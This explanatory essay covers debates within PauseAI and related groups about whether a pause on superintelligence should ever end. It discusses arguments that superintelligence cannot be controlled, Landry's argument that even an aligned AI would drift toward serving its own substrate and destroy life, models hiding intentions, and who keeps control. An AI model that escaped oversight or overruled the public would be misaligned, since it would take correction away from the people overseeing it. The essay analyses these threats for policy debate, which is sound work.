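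A reader of Barten and Meindertsma's op-ed objected that the smarter side can lose if it starts from a bad enough position. The reader wrote that they could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it started without its queen, and that they would lose to an angry bear in a cage despite having a PhD. Another reader answered that AI would also have advantages in knowledge and speed. The bear example is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence must win on its first day. It is a weaker reply to a claim about who stays in control indefinitely, because people decide where bears may live even though bears still win some fights.

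Many alignment researchers accept that people couldn't control a superintelligence by force. Will Petillo, a PauseAI volunteer, explains in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that they hope instead to build one whose goals match people's, so that nobody has to restrain it. Yampolskiy's principle could then be true without leading to harm.

PauseAI can't accept that answer so easily, because its condition for ending the pause also requires democratic control. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule would not be under anyone's control, however kind it was. To meet the condition, it would have to want to obey the public even when it knew better. If Yampolskiy is right, only a superintelligence like this could ever end the pause, and that is a stricter requirement than kindness.

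### Would an aligned AI stay aligned?

Petillo's essay is mainly about another argument, Forrest Landry's substrate-needs convergence. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the research programme AI Safety Camp, has done much to popularize it, and in *The Control Problem* he credits Landry with all the technical reasoning. A substrate is the material something is made of, which is silicon and metal for a computer and mostly carbon compounds and water for a person. Landry and Ellen think that a superintelligence would drift toward serving the needs of its own substrate even if its makers had aligned it perfectly.

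Petillo was leading PauseAI's onboarding team, which welcomes new members, when Haimes (2025) interviewed him for the podcast *Into AI Safety*. He was volunteering almost full time but gave the interview in a personal capacity. He doesn't say in the essay whether he believes Landry's argument, only that he became less sceptical as he understood it better. He sets it out in nine steps, which in simpler words are:

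1. No system, however intelligent, can fully sense, model and act on the world around it.
2. A system that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will end up promoting growth more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original aims.
5. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
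6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines would outcompete living things.
9. A superintelligence will therefore eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever aims its makers gave it.

Petillo compares the unwanted parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but a few resist it and can kill the body. In a machine, the variation could come from code it learned, from replaced hardware, or from old parts connected in new ways. This could happen without anyone intending it and without growth being a goal of the system as a whole. To support step 7, Petillo points out that factories make silicon wafers with temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. People have a reason to limit the damage industry does because they depend on the living world,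 but a self-sufficient machine would not have that reason.

In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, defenders of the argument and readers agreed that it depends mostly on step 5. Petillo explains this step by comparing two physical systems. Nobody can track every atom in a box of gas, but engineers can predict the pressure because the errors cancel out. When three bodies orbit one another, even a tiny error in their starting positions grows exponentially and eventually ruins the forecast. Landry's argument requires that a world changed by an AI be more like the three bodies than the gas.

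Petillo doesn't try to prove step 5. When a reader asked for the proof, a defender of the argument answered that people must first grasp its overall shape, and compared it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also used unfamiliar methods. But Gödel published a proof that other mathematicians could check, and step 5 is a conjecture until somebody does the same for it.

The best reply is that a capable system could correct its errors faster than they spread. People already run complicated machines with very low failure rates, and one reader argued that a superintelligence should find this easier, because building backups and checks takes intelligence. A simple model shows how much correction it would need. Suppose that each month the unwanted parts double, the system removes 60% of them, and ten new ones appear. Each month's total is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the previous one, plus ten,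 so it settles at about 50. If the system removes only 40%, the multiplier is 1.2, and the total rises about ninefold in a year even without new arrivals. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, the system only has to remove more than half of the unwanted parts each month, but according to step 5, no system could keep that up forever.

Defenders expect the share to fall because selection favours whichever parts are hardest to detect, and because a more intelligent system has more components, which can interact in vastly more ways. They accept that backups work well in aircraft, but say that aircraft software isn't constantly changing. One defender cited the Boeing plane that lost a door in flight even though the company had tightened its controls after two fatal crashes. That example shows that errors get through, which nobody disputes, but not that they accumulate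 until aviation as a whole becomes impossible.

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of another Landry essay, claims that a barrier between machines and living things must stay perfect forever, since one pinhole would let through machines that multiply and consume everything. If the barrier has a constant 1% chance of failing each century, it will almost certainly fail within 50,000 years. But if the chance is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2%. So failure isn't certain, even over an endless future, if the risk falls fast enough.

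Another reader of Petillo's essay wondered why an aligned superintelligence wouldn't notice the danger itself. The reader compared such an AI to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will turn him into a monster. If he loves his neighbours, he will kill himself before the full moon. Someone else suggested that he would first make sure no werewolf could bite anyone again. A defender objected that the story assumes the machine starts out aligned and stays aligned long enough to act. Landry's argument makes the same assumption, and it is interesting mainly because it is supposed to apply to AI that starts out aligned. The familiar arguments about misaligned AI already cover a machine that was never aligned.

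Even if Landry is right, he hasn't shown that every kind of superintelligence is fatal. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem, which excludes a superintelligence that depends on human workers for its chips and electricity. The introduction still concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it, presumably because companies would have strong reasons to automate the remaining work. That worry is reasonable, but preventing such automation would require a permanent ban on self-sustaining factories, which is much narrower than a permanent ban on superintelligence.

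### Objections to building even a safe one

If somebody found a way to build a safe superintelligence, the arguments that this is impossible would no longer hold. There would still be objections about who agreed to it, who would control it and what would be left for people to do.

Colbourn bases his case on consent. He thinks many people who work on AI would happily risk everyone's death for a chance of utopia, and he finds it "outrageous" to impose that risk on the world without a democratic mandate. He also says the public doesn't want AI smarter than people, though he admits that his evidence is mostly a survey of Americans and that people elsewhere may be keener. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) quotes Wynd Kaufmyn, an organizer for Stop AI, giving a similar reason. She wanted people to demand that billionaires stop building harmful technology "when we are telling them not to".

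Consent is a good reason to forbid companies to go ahead on their own authority, but it can't justify a ban that would continue even if the public changed its mind. People born in 2080 will not have voted for the ban either, and some of them may be dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence could cure. Colbourn replies that people can have everything they want from AGI, including a cure for ageing, without building it, and that it may just take "a bit longer". This reply is weaker for ageing than for poverty, because everyone who dies during the wait misses the cure.

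Barten and Meindertsma are more concerned about power. They point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want completely different things from a superintelligence. People have always disagreed about values, but a superintelligence could carry out the wishes of "a handful of CEOs" quickly, completely and everywhere. Petillo told Haimes that decisions are now made under a golden rule in which "whoever has the gold makes the rules", and that AI could speed up the centralization of power in the hands of those who control it.

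PauseAI's demand for democratic control is meant to address this. Someone who still wants a permanent ban has to believe that no institution could ever be trusted with such power. They may be right, but a permanent ban needs a powerful institution too. A reader commenting on *Deconfusing Pauses* argued that governments could prevent AGI forever only by stopping scientific progress in general or by watching every person and every computer for signs of forbidden research. The reader thought either would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

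Colbourn thinks much less would be enough. Governments could control computing hardware much as they monitor enriched uranium, and a taboo could deter most of the development that those controls missed. He compares AGI to human reproductive cloning, which he says nobody practises even though no global police force exists to stop it. But very few people want to clone themselves, while a company with a working AGI might become the richest in the world. A taboo on AGI would have to be far stronger to overcome that temptation, and it would have to last for centuries.

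An objection based on human purpose gives a reason to say "never", unlike objections about consent or power, which a fair vote or a better institution could in principle satisfy. Stop AI wants its permanent ban partly because it believes human thought should always come first, and it lists mass job loss alongside extinction among the harms it wants to prevent. Someone who holds this view could refuse a superintelligence that was safe, popular and democratically run, because it would still make the discoveries and decisions that people used to make. Whether that would be a loss depends on what makes a good life, which safety research can't settle. It also isn't obvious that a majority has the right to decide that for everyone forever.

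Some PauseAI members probably sympathize with the case for a permanent pause. Petillo told Haimes that the membership ranges from techno-optimists, who like most technology but think AI is unusually dangerous, to techno-pessimists, who think new technologies are ruining people's ability to make decisions together and that "we just need to stop all of this stuff". He didn't say how many there were of each, or that the pessimists wanted the pause to be permanent, but people who want less technology in general have little reason to want AI development to resume. The pessimists may well be a minority, since PauseAI's FAQ says that most people in the group consider themselves techno-optimists. One reader quoted that passage when complaining to Transformer about the label "anti-AI". Another reader, who wrote as "we", said that PauseAI was "anti-AGI", which could mean opposition to AGI as such or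 only to building it now.

### What the doubters say about restarting

Meindertsma's doubts about alignment are the most significant for PauseAI because he founded it. He and Barten argued that the world could either pause AI at a safe level or keep developing it indefinitely, which they called betting everyone's lives on the laboratories' ability to solve alignment. They thought this a bad bet for three reasons. Existing models sometimes pursue the wrong goal once they leave training. Competition also pushes laboratories to hurry. OpenAI tested and adjusted GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, but within months of that release Google put out a competitor, PaLM 2, without mentioning similar tests. Finally, people usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no chance for a second attempt.

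Better training methods might remove the first of these worries, and regulation the second. The third will still apply after a pause of any length, because whenever a superintelligence is finally built, it will be the first.

They still set terms for going on. Before approving even a model they thought posed no takeover risk, regulators would have to consider indirect effects, such as making it easier to develop open-source AI that is hard to control. For riskier projects, Barten and Meindertsma wanted both a decisive solution to alignment and some way to limit unforeseen side effects. Yet elsewhere in the op-ed they say it is impossible to foresee the side effects of carrying out any version of humanity's values. Developers can sometimes limit unforeseen harm by moving slowly and keeping their steps reversible, but an intelligence explosion would be neither slow nor reversible. Barten and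 Meindertsma never say the pause should be permanent, but their reasoning makes it hard to see how anyone could meet their terms for riskier projects.

Colbourn was more pessimistic, putting the chance of extinction at about 90% if anyone built AGI. He wrote that nobody knew whether safety from a superhuman AI was even possible, and hoped that impossibility proofs, once accepted, would help secure a moratorium. He acknowledged comments from Meindertsma and three other people, but noted that they didn't necessarily endorse all of the essay. The acknowledgment doesn't make Colbourn a member of PauseAI.

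He still called his proposal a "stop (and restart when safe)". Development could resume after nearly all experts agreed that it was safe or after the world's people gave a democratic mandate, and ideally after both, with a global referendum. Governments would write a method for judging the experts' agreement into the original treaty, and would then raise the limits gradually, testing systems along the way. Separately, he asked readers to consider whether people should "just not build AGI at all".

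Colbourn's second way out would let voters choose to resume even if experts put the risk of extinction at 10%, for example because they needed AGI to solve other problems or simply wanted to gamble on utopia. That is a thousand times the risk that Joseph Miller, who organized PauseAI's London protest in May 2024, said he would accept, and PauseAI's treaty measure wouldn't allow it at all, because it requires a guarantee. Although Colbourn is one of the bleakest writers on the subject, he proposed easier terms for ending the pause than PauseAI did. He seems to care less about whether anybody ever takes the risk than about who takes it.

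### Why Stop AI's founders left PauseAI

Stop AI is the group that most clearly wants a permanent halt, and both of its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, came from PauseAI. On an undated preview copy of its website, PauseAI lists Reichstadter as the leader of its mass mobilization team, which helped people start local groups.

Accounts of the split mostly concern civil disobedience. Reichstadter met Kirchner through PauseAI, and according to Morgan the two bonded over direct action, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Holly Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out," and attributed the split to their wish to break the law. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US gave examples of what it had forbidden, such as chaining oneself to OpenAI's doors and stopping people from leaving. According to Slashdot's *How Do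 You Protest AI Development?*, PauseAI's leaders had told Wired in May 2024 that they weren't considering sit-ins.

None of these accounts mentions a quarrel over whether the pause should ever end. The founders may have wanted a permanent ban before they left, but PauseAI had no need to expel anyone for that, since its own proposal allowed for a pause that never ended. Believing that superintelligence can never be safe also doesn't commit anyone to breaking the law. In Landry's argument, the machines do their damage over the long term, which gives people little reason to block a particular door this week.

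Neither founder is still in Stop AI. In a post that Goldman quotes in Fortune, the group said it had removed both men in 2025, but Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. The group expelled Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted another of its leaders. Their successors have talked less about extinction and more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they still demand a permanent ban.

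## The case for leaving the end open, and where members really part

A person can also support a pause without deciding whether it should ever end. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, is the clearest example. She wants governments to stop frontier AI development before they settle what comes next, and she accepts that they may decide never to build superintelligence.

### Pause first, decide later

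In an essay about what she calls "Pause World", Elmore imagines life after governments have signed a treaty, when people would argue less about how much AI they can build and more about how much they should. She lists nine groups of open questions. Only one is about alignment, in which she asks whether alignment is possible, or whether AI must stay "below a certain line forever", and on what principle to draw that line. Her other questions include whether it is ethical to use AI that may be sentient, what leverage people have once employers don't need their labour, and which jobs people should keep even if AI could do them.

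A permanent line would fall between a restart and a total ban. Doctors could use narrow AI to treat cancer, for example, but nobody would ever build a superintelligence. To place the line correctly, though, researchers would need to know when dangerous abilities appear. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore said that anyone who knew this would more or less have solved the problem already.

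Elmore has described the end of the pause in several ways. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, she called for an "indefinite global pause" and said she would stop campaigning if somebody solved safety. If fifty years passed without progress, she thought it would be clearer that people should stop for good. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she suggested taking perhaps a century to look for a safe method, after which humanity might vote on whether to go ahead. In October 2026, she told Shapira that pausing doesn't mean "we have to handle it a certain way in the end". She wanted the decision to wait for better information, public support and democratic deliberation.

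These answers are compatible, but they don't form a single condition. Researchers might solve safety decades before the world is ready to vote, or voters might lose patience before researchers solve it. Elmore leaves it to people in the future to decide what to do in either case.

One reason to leave it to them is that people know so little now, and anyone deciding today what should happen in 2060 has to do it without an independent scientific consensus. Elmore points out that most of today's experts work for the AI industry or depend on it. Academics can't keep up, because the models in a peer-reviewed study are often at least a year old by the time it is published. If companies stopped training ever larger models, independent researchers could catch up, and a consensus could form among people with no stake in the answer.

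Leaving the end open also lets people work together now even if they will disagree later. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, would accept a small risk to get the benefits of aligned AI, while someone who thinks alignment is impossible would never restart development. Both prefer a treaty to no treaty, and their disagreement has no practical effect until somebody claims to have a safe system. When Miller's group marched through London with Pull the Plug in February 2026, the marchers didn't have to agree on whether a pause should ever end. They demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support one, which PauseAI (2026) called the first step towards binding international regulation.

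A pause also lets people decide later whether to build a superintelligence or forbid it, a choice they would lose by building one they can't control. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of AI unnecessarily if alignment turned out to be easy, and a promise to restart in 2050 would be reckless if alignment turned out to be impossible. An open-ended pause is better than either, as long as people can eventually tell which is the case and are willing to act on it.

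### Would an open-ended pause last by default?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that governments would probably extend even a temporary moratorium on AI by default. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no predictable end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

His main reason was that he saw no way to prove a new AI system safe in a strict sense, especially one that might hide its intentions. He doubted developers could meet that standard in decades, or perhaps even centuries. He also expected people with other motives, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs or voters who liked things as they were, to take over the pause. Elmore's list of questions could make such a takeover easier, because she doesn't specify which of them people must answer before a restart. A government could keep the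 pause going until it had dealt with unemployment, however safe the technology had become.

Barnett also thought a pause could become harder to lift the longer it lasted. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so the first company to restart could make years of progress almost overnight, and governments that foresaw the jump might put off the restart again. He cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result in computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued through a five-year pause, a company could do about 400 times as much with the same budget by the end.

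Elmore replies that the trends wouldn't continue. Data centres buy most of the advanced chips, so manufacturers would make fewer if nobody could use them to train frontier models. Engineers would also take other jobs. If both kinds of progress slowed to a quarter of their former speed, the same budget would go only about four and a half times as far after five years. This reply is plausible for chips but weaker for algorithms, because small teams can find better ones without a data centre, and companies allowed only limited computing power would want to use it more efficiently.

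History doesn't clearly support Barnett. His best example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later phased it out completely. But he also listed moratoria that ended quickly, including one that biologists adopted in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues to hold off until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. That condition was hardly more precise than PauseAI's. Yet a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on containment rules early the next year, and most of the research soon resumed.

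The 1974 moratorium shows that people can end a pause without a precise test, but the biologists had two advantages. They could keep microbes in sealed labs or use strains too weak to survive outside. They also mostly judged for themselves whether it was safe to resume their work, which PauseAI would never let AI companies do.

Grace (2026) replies most directly to Barnett in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop AI and then not restart for an extremely long time, because forever is a long time and people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe. She compares people with this worry to a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Her argument is persuasive about a permanent pause, but less so about one that lasts eighty years. Barnett thought people would remember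 AI and still not agree that it was safe.

Elmore doesn't accept that campaigners have to say how the pause would end. On the podcast she said that it would be nice to know the answer, but that "we don't owe it to companies", which in her view owe the public a reasonable guarantee of safety. She is right that the burden of proof should lie with the companies. But patients whose diseases AI might cure would also be waiting. They have done nothing reckless, and could fairly ask what would have to happen before the work resumed.

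When the interviewer suggested that people might need AI to deal with other dangers during a century-long pause, Elmore replied that rushing to build AGI would be riskier than those dangers. She doubted that climate change or nuclear war would kill everyone, and thought AI was the most likely cause of an engineered pandemic that could. If she is right, ending a pause too late is a much smaller mistake than ending it too soon.

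Barnett's essay also supports Elmore on one point. He argued that governments would probably need a global police state to maintain a pause for more than a few decades, because training would eventually become so cheap. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in roughly seven to ten years. But if a pause is so hard to maintain, it seems at least as likely to collapse as to last forever. Barnett could reply that it would either fail or do terrible damage to people's freedom, which is a serious objection to a long pause whether or not its end is defined.

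Governments could reduce the risk of an accidental permanent pause without settling the final test now. PauseAI Global already wants its proposed agency to hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. If the agency also had to report publicly every few years on what evidence was still missing, a government that wanted to continue the pause for some other reason would at least have to give that reason openly.

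### Is alignment solvable?

PauseAI's supporters disagree widely about whether alignment is solvable. Meindertsma, for example, doubts that anyone can build a provably safe system, while Elmore treats the question as open. Neither impossibility arguments nor laboratory successes have settled the question.

Some evidence comes from employees of AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 about slowing development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces some of their comments. A Google DeepMind employee who uses the name Xerxes wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". A signatory from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, thought that people never solve alignment permanently but have to keep investing in it. If so, people may never fully "know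 how" to build these systems safely, and governments would have to decide what level of safety was sufficient.

A success would be easier to recognize than an impossibility. If researchers built increasingly capable systems under the treaty's approved runs, and outsiders could explain and predict how those systems behaved, the sceptics would have to give ground. Failure proves much less. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that alignment is solvable and that, if it is, researchers have a 2% chance of solving it each year. After fifty years without success, she should still put the chance that it is solvable at

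0.98⁵⁰ ÷ (1 + 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 27%

If she had expected a 5% chance of success each year, the answer would be about 7%. Elmore's fifty years would be strong evidence to people who had expected a quick solution but only moderate evidence to people who had expected a slow one. Members who disagree about alignment today could still disagree in 2076, after seeing the same research fail.

### Could public consent make it acceptable?

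On the podcast, Elmore said she would feel "a lot better" about going ahead if humanity first tried every way of making AI safe and then voted, in a truly representative worldwide discussion, to accept the remaining risk. She stressed that this was her own preference and that others didn't have to share it. PauseAI Global's treaty measure has no exception for a vote.

Miller and Elmore might give opposite answers to the same proposal. If scientists put the risk of extinction at 1% and 70% of the world's voters wanted to go ahead, Elmore might accept the result, but the risk would be a hundred times what Miller said he would tolerate. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 and nobody had voted, the risk would be within Miller's limit, but Elmore would still want the public to decide. Neither has commented on these cases, and both might change their minds if they faced a real decision.

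Elmore also disagrees with Shapira, a PauseAI US volunteer, about what counts as consent. In their October 2026 conversation they discussed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Shapira thinks this takes enough account of consent. Elmore objected that Yudkowsky once hoped his own small team would build such a system and use it to change the world without anyone else's agreement. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to building it.

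The disagreement affects how a pause would end. If what people would want on reflection is enough, a laboratory with a well-aligned system might claim permission without asking anyone, because the system could work out what people would have said. If people must actually consent, the laboratory would have to wait for the vote even if its system were perfect. PauseAI's demand for democratic control fits Elmore's view much better.

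Elmore sets a lower bar for starting a pause than for ending one. In the Pause World essay, she says even a treaty between the United States and China would represent humanity better than the current race does. She wants a worldwide vote before anyone goes ahead with a risky system. The difference is reasonable because only the pause is reversible. But the more than six billion people outside those two countries might have to live with a pause they never voted for, and could end it only through a worldwide referendum, which nobody has ever organized.

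Research could help answer questions such as how many people in each country would accept a given risk and whether they change their minds after hearing both sides, but it can't settle whether a majority may put everyone else's lives at risk. People would also need reliable facts about the AI systems. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, wrote that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack information about training, internal use and risks. Someone who thinks a vote could end the pause should therefore want companies to disclose much more, whether or not governments ever agree to a pause.

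### Does admitting that it may be permanent win or lose support?

PauseAI took a small risk by removing the word "temporary" from its statement. A campaigner who wants as many supporters as possible would want to know whether PauseAI should also say openly that the pause might never end.

Comments from company employees suggest that the possibility of a very long halt would drive away some who want AI to slow down, but not others. Viemccoy signed the July statement but opposes stopping AI, and promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". He also said he wouldn't accept a bureaucracy that set endless gates nobody could pass, which is close to how critics describe PauseAI's condition. But Micah Carroll, another OpenAI employee, wrote that the world might soon urgently want either an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

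The public may react differently. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* argues that most people would rather stop an industry that is trying to replace them than build a "pause button" that somebody might press one day. Its author recommended the button for most of the time he spent writing a book on the subject, but came to think its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. He gives no figures to show that stopping is more popular, but insiders have misjudged the public before. Elmore recalls that people in the AI safety community advised the Future of Life Institute against its 2023 letter because they thought the public wasn't ready, and that polls soon afterwards found mostly positive responses even to a six-month pause.

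Those polls don't show what people think of a pause that might be permanent. The poll that accompanied the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't either, because it doesn't distinguish between people who agreed with the Statement but would drop their objection once scientists thought superintelligence was safe, and people who agreed and would never want it.

A better survey would randomly assign people to groups that read different statements. One group might read that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another would read the same sentence with "even if that never happens" added, and a third would read that nobody should ever build it, safe or not. With about a thousand people in each group, a gap of more than four or five percentage points between any two would be unlikely to be chance. The survey would show how the wording affects strangers, but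 not whether it makes people more willing to volunteer or protest.

Even less is known about PauseAI's own members. Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether they think the pause should ever end. Those who have spoken publicly are mostly leaders, organizers and podcast guests, who may not be typical. A survey from before September 2026 would also be out of date, since hundreds of people signed up in one week that month.

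### The slowdown proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that the company employees signed that July, asked for much less than a pause. It asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but it didn't call on anyone to use them yet. More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

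Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. The statement attracted them by leaving the difficult decision open, much as Elmore does. Viemccoy, who opposes stopping, and Carroll, who could imagine an indefinite ban, could both sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was too soft, but he noticed that buying time to "address emerging risks" could include addressing the risk of superintelligence "by just not going there".

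Amodei clarified his position in September, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him describing this as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In a second essay at the end of November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

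Amodei had therefore explicitly refused what the London marchers demanded in February. His reasons also show why the question of how a pause should end must eventually be answered. He said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone at PauseAI could agree with that and still oppose him completely, because PauseAI wants development to stop until somebody shows that it can be done safely, and Amodei would continue in the meantime.

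Neither PauseAI organization seems to have issued a widely reported response to the July statement or Amodei's essays, so the best evidence is what individuals said and did. Shapira welcomed the statement as one of several signs that prominent people were "coming around to the same page". Elmore told him that pausing should come before any other step, because people shouldn't make a problem worse while they work out a plan. By that reasoning, a slowdown can't substitute for a pause.

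In practice, volunteers for PauseAI US have helped politicians who want less than a pause. Shapira and another volunteer spoke to senior congressional staff who at first ruled out a treaty. A couple of weeks later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, staff were asking how much money the US AI Safety Institute should get. Without insisting on the treaty, the volunteers answered that it should get more than the 85 million they said Britain was already spending. Elmore was delighted that congressional offices now wanted help with legislation, and said her organization would have to move from basic education to more complicated legal questions.

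There is no public sign that PauseAI's members split over such compromises in 2026. The two organizations broke over conduct, and both support lesser measures. Members had not yet had to choose between those measures and a pause, because they can ask for both more safety funding and a treaty. They would face a harder choice if governments offered a binding slowdown on condition that campaigners stopped asking for a pause. On the podcast, Elmore had said she was open in principle to policies that led to "pausing or dramatically slowing". Someone who wants superintelligence eventually might be satisfied with a slowdown that gave researchers enough time, but someone who thinks it can never be safe would gain only a few years.

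Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a plan that would divide them in a different way. He and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. PauseAI's supporters could welcome the beginning of this plan, but PauseAI's condition doesn't allow a pause to end because a rival refused to stop, before anyone has learned how to build a superintelligence safely.
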